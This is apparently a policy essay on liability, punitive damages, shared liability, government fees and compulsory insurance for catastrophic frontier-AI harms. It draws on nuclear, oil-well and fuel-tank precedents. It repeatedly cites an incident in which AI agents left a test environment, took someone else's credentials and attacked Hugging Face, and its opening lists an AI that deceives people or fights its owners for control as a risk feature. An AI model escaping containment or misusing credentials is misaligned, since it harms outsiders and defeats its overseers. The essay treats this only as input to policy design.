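- it acts as an agent
- it can do a wide range of tasks
- it deceives people intentionally
- its values change greatly
- it fights its owners for control of itself
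- it steals property from others
- its owners monitor it negligently

OpenAI's systems in the Hugging Face attack had three of the features, because they were agents, could do many tasks, and obtained someone else's credentials. The parties would probably dispute whether OpenAI had monitored the agents negligently, and whether leaving the test environment counted as fighting for control. If a court found both to be true, the damages in the earlier example would rise from $81 million to $729 million.

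Weil told AXRP that many of these features are not simply present or absent, and that Hanson has no good reason to weight them equally. The example supports his objection, since two contestable findings increase the damages ninefold. The formula also ignores the probability of catastrophe. With all eight features present, the damages would be $19.7 billion whether the chance of extinction had been one in a billion or one in ten. A legislature could enact a better formula. Weil would welcome one that tracked the risk and used quantities a jury could estimate, but he does not think anyone can write it yet.

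### Constitutional and statutory limits

Weil regards strict liability as a modest change for American courts to make and his form of punitive damages as a much larger one. To award such damages, state courts would have to stop requiring malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court would also have to accept that the awards satisfied constitutional due process, which includes fair notice of a possible penalty.

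The drug-trial participants would each receive punitive damages 200 times their compensation, far above the Supreme Court's usual ceiling of about ten times. But the Court has made exceptions. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual damages, and the main opinion took into account the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. That reasoning supports Weil's idea of charging for a near miss.

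*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is harder for Weil to overcome. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. In Weil's scheme, nearly all of N is potential harm to other people.

Weil suggests that a statute could meet the due-process objection by warning developers in advance. This would help with notice, but it might not change whose injuries a jury may punish a developer for. A legislature could instead impose a civil penalty payable to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

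Another problem is that wrongful-death law in almost every state compensates survivors for their own losses, but not for what life was worth to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would award no damages for a quick and painless human extinction, because there would be no survivors to compensate. Weil doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would go that far, but he would change the law to rule it out.

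He admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he hopes that lawmakers alarmed enough to consider banning frontier models will see liability as a milder choice. He was still promoting the scheme in February 2026, when he was due to present it, along with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, at a talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

### Making rivals pay

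*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making all the other frontier developers pay what a bankrupt one could not. The proposal is modeled on American state insurance guaranty associations, which pay a failed insurer's policyholders' claims, within limits, and charge the surviving insurers.

Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage. If a developer with $50 billion in assets caused the same damage, it would lose everything, and Friedman would charge its rivals the remaining $75 billion. He would divide that sum according to how risky each rival was, using measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and revenue from AI. These measures are easy to obtain, but they mostly reflect size. Unless the formula also took account of precautions, a large, careful developer would pay more than a small, reckless one.

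*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman 2025) explains that the scheme is also meant to make competitors police one another. Suppose five rivals would each owe $15 billion after a disaster, and inspections costing $100 million would cut the chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The inspections would save each rival $75 million in expected payments, or $375 million in total. No rival would pay for the inspections alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. If they split the cost, each would spend $20 million to save $75 million.

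Developers would therefore need an agreement to monitor one another. Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms compete for clients but insure one another through mutuals, which are insurers owned by their members. A mutual for frontier developers could inspect its members, charge risky ones more and offer more cover to those with better safety practices. But a reckless developer could refuse to join, and the others would still owe its unpaid damages. A law that made rivals pay should also give them, or an inspector acting for them, a right to examine one another's safety work.

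Even with that right, competitors might miss the danger. OpenAI overlooked warning signs from its own agents, and its competitors would have known less. They could also exaggerate a rival's risks to delay its next model. Friedman relies on incentives and comparisons with other industries, which make some monitoring plausible but do not show that it would reduce catastrophic risk.

Cooperation among competitors also raises antitrust concerns. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the rule of reason, the test American courts use to weigh an agreement's effects on competition. Agreements to share safety tools are likely to survive it, but an agreement to delay new models is more doubtful. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Friedman suggests an express exemption from antitrust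 law, but established developers could use a broad one to keep out newcomers. Requiring a regulator to approve each agreement would reduce that danger.

Making rivals share the bill could encourage risk-taking. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals would pay only after the responsible developer had exhausted its assets, so that developer's incentive to take care would be no weaker than under ordinary liability. He would consider exceptions for a developer whose collapse might set back safety research or leave its technology with less scrupulous owners. A developer that expected an exception would have less incentive to take care, as it would if it expected a government bailout. Requiring it to repay its rivals over time would reduce this problem.

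Shared liability raises the limit on payment from one company's assets to those of the industry. That could cover a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, but probably not one like the coronavirus pandemic, which Friedman notes cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An AI catastrophe could also destroy much of the industry's value just when the money was due, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. The scheme could instead help pay a $400 billion award under Weil's plan, which would give rivals a reason to care about the uninsurable risk as well.

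### A government fee before training

Under Trout's plan, a developer would pay whether or not an accident happened. The government would act as insurer of last resort for AI disasters and charge a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power. A government agency would put a cost on various disasters, and experts would estimate how likely each one is. The fee would be the sum of each disaster's cost multiplied by its probability. The fees for extinction alone, valuing each life at $10 million, would be as follows.

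| Estimated chance of extinction from the training run | Fee |
|---|---|
| One in 10 billion | $8 million |
| One in a billion | $80 million |
| One in 10 million | $8 billion |
| One in a million | $80 billion |

A developer could afford many of these fees even if it couldn't pay for the disaster itself. But the fees at the bottom of the table would amount to a ban for most developers, so small differences in estimates of tiny probabilities would determine who could train a model.

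Trout would obtain the estimates through a regular, perhaps annual, survey using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimates and predict what the others will say. They earn more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. If 40% of respondents choose one in 10 million, but the average prediction was 25%, those who chose it receive a bonus.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. People who hold a view give higher estimates of its popularity than people who reject it, so the group as a whole tends to underestimate it. A respondent's honest answer is therefore the best guess at which answer will be surprisingly common, if most other respondents are also honest.

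The respondents would include developers because they know things outsiders do not, but developers would want low fees. Trout would therefore make independent experts the great majority of respondents. He would also either pay bonuses large enough to outweigh the gain from lying or ignore a developer's answer when setting its own fee. Ignoring the answer would remove the developer's incentive to underestimate its own fee, but it might then exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would heavily fine developers that coordinated their answers and reward whistleblowers.

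The survey checks experts' answers only against one another, not against actual catastrophes, so it cannot correct a mistake that most of the experts share. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Weil's objection to a tax on AI risk also applies to this fee, but his own scheme requires a court to estimate the risk after an accident, and it charges nothing if no accident precedes the catastrophe. Trout's plan is therefore better suited to a catastrophe that comes without warning, even if its fees are rough estimates.

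The fee must also give developers a reason to take precautions. Trout criticises the American nuclear indemnity programme for basing its charges on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in efficiency. This has the same weakness if developers with equally large training runs pay the same fee regardless of their safeguards. Trout mentions individual fees but does not explain in detail how safeguards would reduce them.

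Another objection to government cover is that developers would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could encourage moral hazard and a "race to the bottom" in regulation. Trout answers that the prospect of a bailout already exposes governments to much of this risk. A fee that covered the full expected cost would make developers pay for their protection, but a fee set lower for political reasons would subsidise dangerous projects. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that a government offering such protection could demand security measures and transparency in return.

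After extinction, the government could not pay anyone either, so for that risk the fee works as a tax rather than as insurance. Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through quadratic financing, a matching scheme that favours projects with several supporters. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to set a project's total funding. If one developer gave a project $5 million, the government would add nothing. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. This would reward developers for funding research they all need, but it would also tempt them to support one another's projects to collect the public money.

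## How compulsory insurance would work

An insurance mandate would provide money for damages that a developer could not pay itself. Developers would also pay a yearly premium for the small chance of a future accident. A mandate is meant for catastrophes that insurers can cover, unlike the larger ones for which Trout designed his government fee. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay.

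### From the trigger to the claim

A legislature first has to decide when a developer must have cover. A duty that began at release would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Training would be early enough, but nobody can test a model's dangerous capabilities before the model exists. A law could require a basic amount of cover before any training run above a set amount of computing power, and more if tests later showed that the model could, say, carry out a cyberattack unaided.

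*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the government set minimum coverage amounts for different circumstances and check that insurers are solvent. Officials would not have to judge which models are safe. Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole operation. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or found capabilities beyond those already tested.

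Trout suggests requiring at least $2 billion of coverage, only from the few developers at the frontier and only for named catastrophic risks. Insurers could not apply their usual exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He expects much less from a mandate of about $100 million that covered many companies and everyday errors, because insurers would compete for that business, price it roughly and wait to learn more from claims.

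Trout would also stop developers from insuring themselves. Many large companies own a "pure captive", an insurer whose only customer is its parent company. The biggest developers, such as Google and Microsoft, could already pay $20 billion in damages, so they gain little from an insurer's money. They could gain more from the independent judgement of risk that an outside insurer, unlike a captive, can provide. That judgement might counter overconfidence or pressure to release early.

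Before selling a policy, an insurer estimates how likely claims are and how large they might be, a process called underwriting. Car insurers use records of millions of past accidents, but frontier AI has few comparable records, and they go out of date as models change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore recommends using test results instead. An insurer might hire specialists to attack a developer's test environment, measure how often agents escape and check who receives the alarm. Weil expects premiums to depend on training compute, safety evaluations and how widely the developer deploys its models, with a surcharge where the evidence is unclear.

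An insurer can also set conditions in the policy. Cyber insurers often require customers to use multi-factor authentication, and an AI insurer could require sealed test environments or constant monitoring of agents, then inspect these safeguards during the year. Under a mandate, a developer that lost its cover would have to stop the insured activity, so an insurer's refusal to cover it would have much the same effect as a regulator's stop order.

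After an accident, a liability insurer pays only what the developer owes. Victims would still have to prove duty and causation, and businesses would still have trouble recovering purely economic losses. A mandate would therefore help victims collect compensation only if they could establish liability. It would also need to address delayed harm, because many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a developer published a model's weights and let its policy lapse, and the model caused a disaster three years later, such a policy would pay nothing. The law could prevent this by requiring developers to stay insured for several years after releasing a model.

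### When the premium rewards care

The developer in the earlier example has $1 billion in assets and faces a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. It can halve that chance for $20 million, but without insurance, this precaution saves it only $5 million in expected damages. Suppose the law requires the developer to buy insurance, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the claims it expects to pay.

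| Required cover | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The saving is 0.5% of the cover, so the precaution pays for itself once required cover exceeds $4 billion. The developer would also risk $1 billion of its own money on losses above the policy limit, which lowers the threshold to $3 billion. Real insurers charge more than their expected claims. Trout says they usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums, so premiums are roughly twice the expected claims. If that markup were proportional to the risk, the saving on premiums alone would justify the precaution at $2 billion of cover.

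Cover large enough to encourage the precaution may still be too small to stop a project that should not go ahead. The earlier project would earn the developer $60 million but cost society $70 million even with the precaution. With $4 billion of cover at the premiums in the table, the developer would pay $20 million for the precaution and $20 million for insurance, so it would still go ahead. The project would stop being profitable only if the law required about $8 billion of cover, or $7 billion counting the developer's own assets.

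This depends on the insurer knowing whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it cannot tell, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by being careful. An insurer that understood this would assume the developer had not taken the precaution and charge $100 million for $10 billion of cover.

Insurance can then increase the expected harm. An uninsured developer with $5 billion in assets would buy the precaution because it has enough to lose. If it had $10 billion of cover at a fixed price, it would have no financial reason to do so, and expected harm would rise from $50 million to $100 million. The standard remedy for this problem, known as moral hazard, is a deductible, a part of each loss that the insured party pays. In this example, the deductible would have to be $4 billion to justify a $20 million precaution. The developer with $1 billion could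 not pay that, although it most needs insurance.

Inspection is the better remedy here. The precaution reduces expected harm by $50 million and costs $20 million, so the insurer and developer could together spend up to $30 million a year checking it without losing money. But the insurer has to examine the precaution itself. Anthropic believed its test environments were sealed until it reviewed them after the Hugging Face attack, and an insurer that had only read Anthropic's description would have made the same mistake.

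Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study of cyber insurance Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could price each AI company's risk separately. They expect premiums to depend on simple facts such as the size of a company's operations. Trout replies that even a crude premium makes dangerous activity more expensive, and that insurers can require precautions even if they cannot price them. He is right that a crude premium makes the activity more expensive, but a premium based on size would reward a company for making a training run smaller, not for making it safer.

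### The American nuclear scheme

The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without insurance, and no single insurer wanted to cover a reactor. Congress required operators to carry insurance, and insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers.

Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes, whichever plant failed. Since an inflation adjustment in 2023, each owner can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With roughly 95 reactors, these shared payments could total about $15 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses an older figure of about $13 billion.

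The Act caps liability at the total of the private cover and the shared payments, roughly $16 billion per accident. If damage exceeds the cap, Congress must consider further compensation, but victims are not guaranteed any particular amount. Victims might also have to wait, because an owner pays at most about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years unless the government advanced the money. No accident has yet required the shared payments. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a Pennsylvania reactor partly melted down, cost insurers about $71 million.

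The scheme also makes the operator's cover pay on behalf of anyone liable for an accident, though victims can still sue the company that built the reactor. The Paris Convention, which applies in much of Western Europe, goes further and makes only the operator legally liable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* lists the convention's minimum cover as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. That €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American total, most of which comes from other reactor owners.

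*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying much of this for AI. Frontier developers would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Their liability for these events would be strict, limited and exclusive.

Under exclusive liability, only the developer would need catastrophe cover, so insurers would not have to divide their capacity among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that use the models. But it would also protect a customer that used a model recklessly, unless the developer could recover money from that customer afterwards. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by leaving other parties liable under existing law.

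The limit is harder to defend. It gives insurers a known maximum loss, without which they might not sell cover, but like a shortage of assets, it gives developers no extra reason to prevent losses above it. Trout thinks a high limit would weaken incentives only slightly, since beyond some point larger awards would lead to little extra care. That is plausible when the same precautions prevent both smaller and larger accidents, but less so when the larger ones require separate precautions.

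A cap also conflicts with Weil's plan to charge for near misses through punitive damages. That plan works only if awards can grow with the danger. California and New York bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so an insurance mandate in those states would not cover the awards Weil relies on unless their legislatures changed that rule.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. The nuclear industry also spreads its shared payments across more companies; to match the total, five frontier developers would have to owe $3 billion each. Reactor accidents tend to happen one at a time, whereas a fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. The United States also has no regulator for frontier models comparable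 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke an operator's licence.

### When insurers reduce harm

Insurers profit when claims total less than premiums. They can achieve this by preventing accidents, but also by excluding dangerous risks, raising prices or hiring better lawyers. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out the conditions under which prevention is the most profitable option.

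Large policies give insurers more reason to inspect their customers. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. It is worth sending an engineer to inspect one customer with a $2 billion policy, but not 20,000 customers with $100,000 policies. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers less safe. Its judgements broadly agree with the government regulator's.

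A specialised insurer without competitors also has more reason to pay for safety research. In a competitive market, if an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival may then offer that customer a lower premium. A monopoly insurer avoids this problem, but under negligence law it may prefer to keep the whole industry's standard of care low, because courts often judge care by an industry's usual practice. Under strict liability, it gains nothing by doing so.

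A negligence rule would also tempt AI insurers to keep damaging evidence confidential. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers already do this by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach confidential, which lowers the insured company's bill but stops other companies from learning how the attack worked.

Insurers cannot control some risks under any legal rule. Asbestos caused illness decades after exposure, so insurers could not adjust premiums in time to change anyone's conduct. Criminals adapt to whatever precautions insurers demand, and ransomware insurance may attract attackers who expect a quick payment. Much of the danger from frontier models involves criminal misuse, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says insurers will always struggle to control.

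Insurers can sometimes price a disaster they have never seen, if they have foreseen that it could happen. A 1981 study used nuclear premiums to calculate that insurers were assuming one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation. The leading government-commissioned estimate was one every 20,000 years. Trout cites later accident data showing that the insurers' figure was closer. Insurers knew that a reactor could melt down, but they had not considered an attack like that of 11 September 2001, and had usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. In the 2020 pandemic, life insurers coped well because they had modelled pandemics, while business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns.

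Insurers of frontier AI would have a few wealthy customers and face large possible losses. Both conditions favour prevention, but the speed of change and the role of criminals count against it. Trout concludes that insurance could make developers considerably safer, but only under a mandate designed for that purpose. His argument is strongest for known dangers, such as agents escaping from a test, and weakest for failures that nobody has thought to include in a policy.

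### Where the money could come from

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that few would offer more than $500 million of catastrophe cover to a frontier developer. A law that required $2 billion could therefore halt development completely because nobody would sell the policy, an outcome Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". Weil is not troubled if some developers cannot afford their premiums, since a high price may show that a project is not worth its risk. But if no insurer sold the cover at any price, safe projects would stop along with dangerous ones.

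Trout prefers an industry mutual, which Friedman also suggests. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, elect its board and share any surplus, so each would have a reason to inspect the others. If they refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks the ordinary market will not cover. Trout expects this pool to cost developers more than a mutual would and to prevent fewer accidents.

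His model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that American plant owners formed after Three Mile Island. To buy its policies, an owner must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. The institute once leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives. Few commercial insurers would go that far. But the nuclear mutual covers damage to its members' own plants, so they have an obvious interest in the inspections. An AI mutual would cover harm to outsiders, and its members would care about that harm only as far as the law made them pay for it.

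The nuclear history also casts doubt on Friedman's hope that sharing the bill after a disaster would alone make companies police one another. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, but plant owners did not build an effective system of mutual inspection until after the 1979 accident. Trout concludes that companies respond more to premiums they pay in advance.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how a developer could issue one. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest every year. Investors get their money back at the end of the bond's term unless a defined disaster occurs, in which case some or all of it goes towards compensation.

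Defining the disaster that triggers a bond's payout is difficult. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, but victims and investors might wait years for a verdict. It could pay when an AI system gains unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing resources, which is quicker to establish but may not match the harm. It could also pay when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about which developer was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

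Investors want a high return for a risk they cannot measure well. An article in AI Frontiers assumes a 2% expected annual loss and interest of 10% to 14%. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

On the same pricing assumptions, $10 billion of bonds would cost the developer in the running example $500 million to $700 million a year without the precaution and half that with it, so the $20 million precaution would save the developer far more than it cost. But because the bonds cost several times the expected harm, they would also stop a project that earned $200 million and cost society only $70 million.

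The article proposes that investors rely on an independent index of each developer's safety practices instead of inspecting laboratories themselves. The index would determine part of the interest rate, "like credit ratings in debt markets". Credit ratings are an awkward model, since before the 2008 financial crisis issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. An AI index would need funding that did not depend on the developers being graded.

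Governments can cover losses too large for the private market. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress then passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares losses of up to $100 billion a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls this programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government a modest net income. A government that backed AI insurance could also give insurers summaries of its classified tests for weapons-related capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce.

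| Source of cover | Who bears the loss | Plausible size | Why developers would take more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurers | Insurers' shareholders | Up to about $500 million per developer | Premiums and policy conditions |
| Industry mutual | The other developers | Depends on what members pay in | Inspection by fellow members |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | $350 million to $500 million at first | Interest linked to a safety index |
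| Public backstop | Taxpayers | $100 billion a year in the terrorism programme | Only if the government charges for risk or sets conditions |

A developer could combine these sources, for example by buying $500 million of commercial cover, relying on a mutual for the next few billion and having the government cover losses above that. The mutual matters most because it would have to supply most of the cover between $500 million and the $4 billion at which the precaution pays for itself.

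### The market in 2026

Most existing insurance cover for AI is accidental. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 came from policies that don't mention such agents. Insurers call this "silent" cover. It helps customers, since American courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in their favour. But an insurer that doesn't know it is covering a risk won't charge for it or try to reduce it.

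Insurers have begun to remove cover for generative AI from American general liability policies. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard exclusions written by Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for the industry. The broadest version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower version excludes only the last category. The forms are optional, so two businesses with otherwise similar policies may have very different protection.

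Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors. Google Cloud works with Chubb and other insurers to offer cover to businesses that use its services. Such a policy might help a retailer whose chatbot made a costly mistake, but it would not pay for a catastrophe caused by Google's own training or testing.

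Selling to these businesses carries its own risk, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If one of them released a faulty update, thousands of insured businesses could claim at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the model's supplier. This makes financial sense for insurers, but it leaves businesses without cover for a failure they can do little to prevent.

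Frontier developers can buy much less insurance than a serious mandate would require. In October 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Trout estimated in 2025 that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost about 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. Cyber insurance usually costs 0.05% to 0.5%.

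At a premium rate of 10%, $500 million of cover would cost $50 million. For the developer in the running example, the insurer's expected claims would be only $5 million. The developer would buy the precaution if it halved the whole premium, saving $25 million, but not if it lowered the premium only by halving expected claims, saving $2.5 million. Most of the premium reflects the insurer's uncertainty, so a developer might save more by giving the insurer better evidence about the risk than by making its systems safer.

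The main laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, do not require insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with liability for death and injury capped at €2 million, but the Commission left compulsory insurance out of its 2022 liability proposal. Narrower mandates cover particular uses of AI. For example, companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must have $5 million in insurance, a bond for that amount, or proof that they can pay it themselves.

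### Insurers or licensed verifiers

American legislators have shown more interest in independent verification organisations, licensed private inspectors of the kind Ball proposed. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire them. In spring 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot programme under which the state may approve up to five of these organisations. A company with a certificate would have some help in court but not complete protection.

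In his July 2026 article, Weil compares verifiers chosen and paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies before 2008. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but if it wins a contract by underestimating the danger, it has to pay the resulting claims.

Ball answers that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Supporters also argue that verifiers would understand the technology better than officials and could update their standards faster than a legislature. Their favourite example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests.

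Weil points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and that it earned its reputation while it answered to them. He thinks it works for manufacturers to pay the laboratory today because toaster buyers are also the people a toaster might burn, so they look for the laboratory's mark. Frontier AI is different because the victim may be an outsider, as Hugging Face was.

Regulators would also find insurers easier to oversee than verifiers, because they already check that insurers can pay their claims. But regulators would still have to watch for insurers that cut prices to win customers and leave the losses to later managers, as happens in other insurance markets.

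The case for insurers weakens as the possible harm grows. Weil concedes that for an extreme and unlikely catastrophe, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it could not pay the claims. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. For those risks, the case for licensed verifiers is stronger, because a government can tell them to test for a catastrophe that no insurer would price.

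Weil suggests amending the FRONTIER Act to connect verification with insurance. An insurer could hire the same specialists that the bill would have the developer hire. They would run the same tests, but their client would be the insurer, which could lose a great deal of money if their report were too lenient.

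## Evidence on whether liability and insurance reduce accidents

Nobody can yet test whether insurers would make frontier developers safer, since no law has required them to insure against a catastrophe. The best evidence comes from older industries in which a government changed the rules on liability or insurance and researchers compared accidents before and after.

Accidents may fall after a rule change for other reasons, such as better equipment, so the more convincing studies include companies that the change did not affect. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. He admits that people on both sides of the debate, himself included, have mostly listed examples of insurers succeeding or failing.

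### Oil wells in Texas

Texas oil and gas producers must plug the wells they abandon to keep oil and salt water out of the groundwater. A small producer could once escape much of this cost by going bankrupt. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to hold a bond, typically an insurer's promise to pay if the producer failed to clean up. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records to measure the effects.

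The rule applied to each firm from the date its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already needed a bond with that of firms that did not yet need one. Output at the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5%, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

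Many small firms left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives exit rates for producers that were active before 1997. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%.

Departing firms left behind 65% fewer unplugged wells per lease operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts, in which oil or gas erupts from a well, fell by 69%. The result for violations is more reliable than the one for blowouts. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations fell among small producers but barely changed among large ones, which suggests that the bonds caused the fall. An industry-wide change, such as a new drilling technique, would probably have affected both groups.

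Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared Texas with Louisiana, which had not changed its rules. This comparison reduced the estimated effect to 51%. He also counted violations and blowouts starting in June 2001, nine months before any firm needed a bond under the new law, so part of the measured fall must reflect firms preparing for the rule or some other cause.

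Texas required an operator with 100 or more wells to post a bond of only $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, according to a bill in the Texas Legislature that would raise the amount. In 2015 such bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). The cost of abandoned wells has since reached a record $202 million, as Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*.

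These small bonds probably had such a large effect because insurers charged higher premiums to producers with weaker finances and worse safety records. But producers can still avoid cleanup costs by selling old wells to weaker companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American firms often transfer low-revenue wells to lower-revenue firms, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. A frontier developer could likewise avoid liability by moving a dangerous test to a poorly funded subsidiary, unless the law also made the parent company liable.

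### Underground fuel tanks

In Texas, uninsured firms had to obtain cover. Michigan's experience with underground fuel tanks is better evidence on how an insurer should set its prices, because the tank owners had cover both before and after the change in pricing. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana.

Federal rules issued in 1988 required petrol stations and other tank owners to have $1 million of cover for each leak. The three states set up public funds that typically charged about $100 a tank each year, whatever its age or condition, and paid most claims from fuel taxes. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

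Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The table shows the average number of leaks a year per 100 sites, including closed sites.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
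| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell more than Illinois's did, by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this extra reduction meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved roughly $400 million in cleanup costs.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison, because Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. By that comparison, private insurance still had a substantial benefit, preventing about 0.95 leaks per 100 sites each year, or roughly 2,000 over the eight years.

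About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from site closures. The two states lost similar shares of their sites, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked more often. The other half came from sites that stayed open, where owners removed or replaced more of their old tanks. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early could save a station about $3,300 in premiums. Yin and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2,700, so the premium was high enough to make early replacement worthwhile.

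The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its system. Michigan's owners may also have reported fewer leaks once a report could raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues consider this unlikely because owners risked fines of $11,000 a day and buyers usually tested a site before buying it, but they cannot rule it out. They wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

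Trout's proposed government fee for training runs would have the same fault as the Illinois fund if it depended only on computing power.

### Tanker spills after 1990

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. For large tankers, the Act raised the limit on the owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of the ship's size. It removed the limit for gross negligence or breaches of federal safety rules, and required owners to prove they could pay. It also required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a ship could scrape a rock without spilling its oil.

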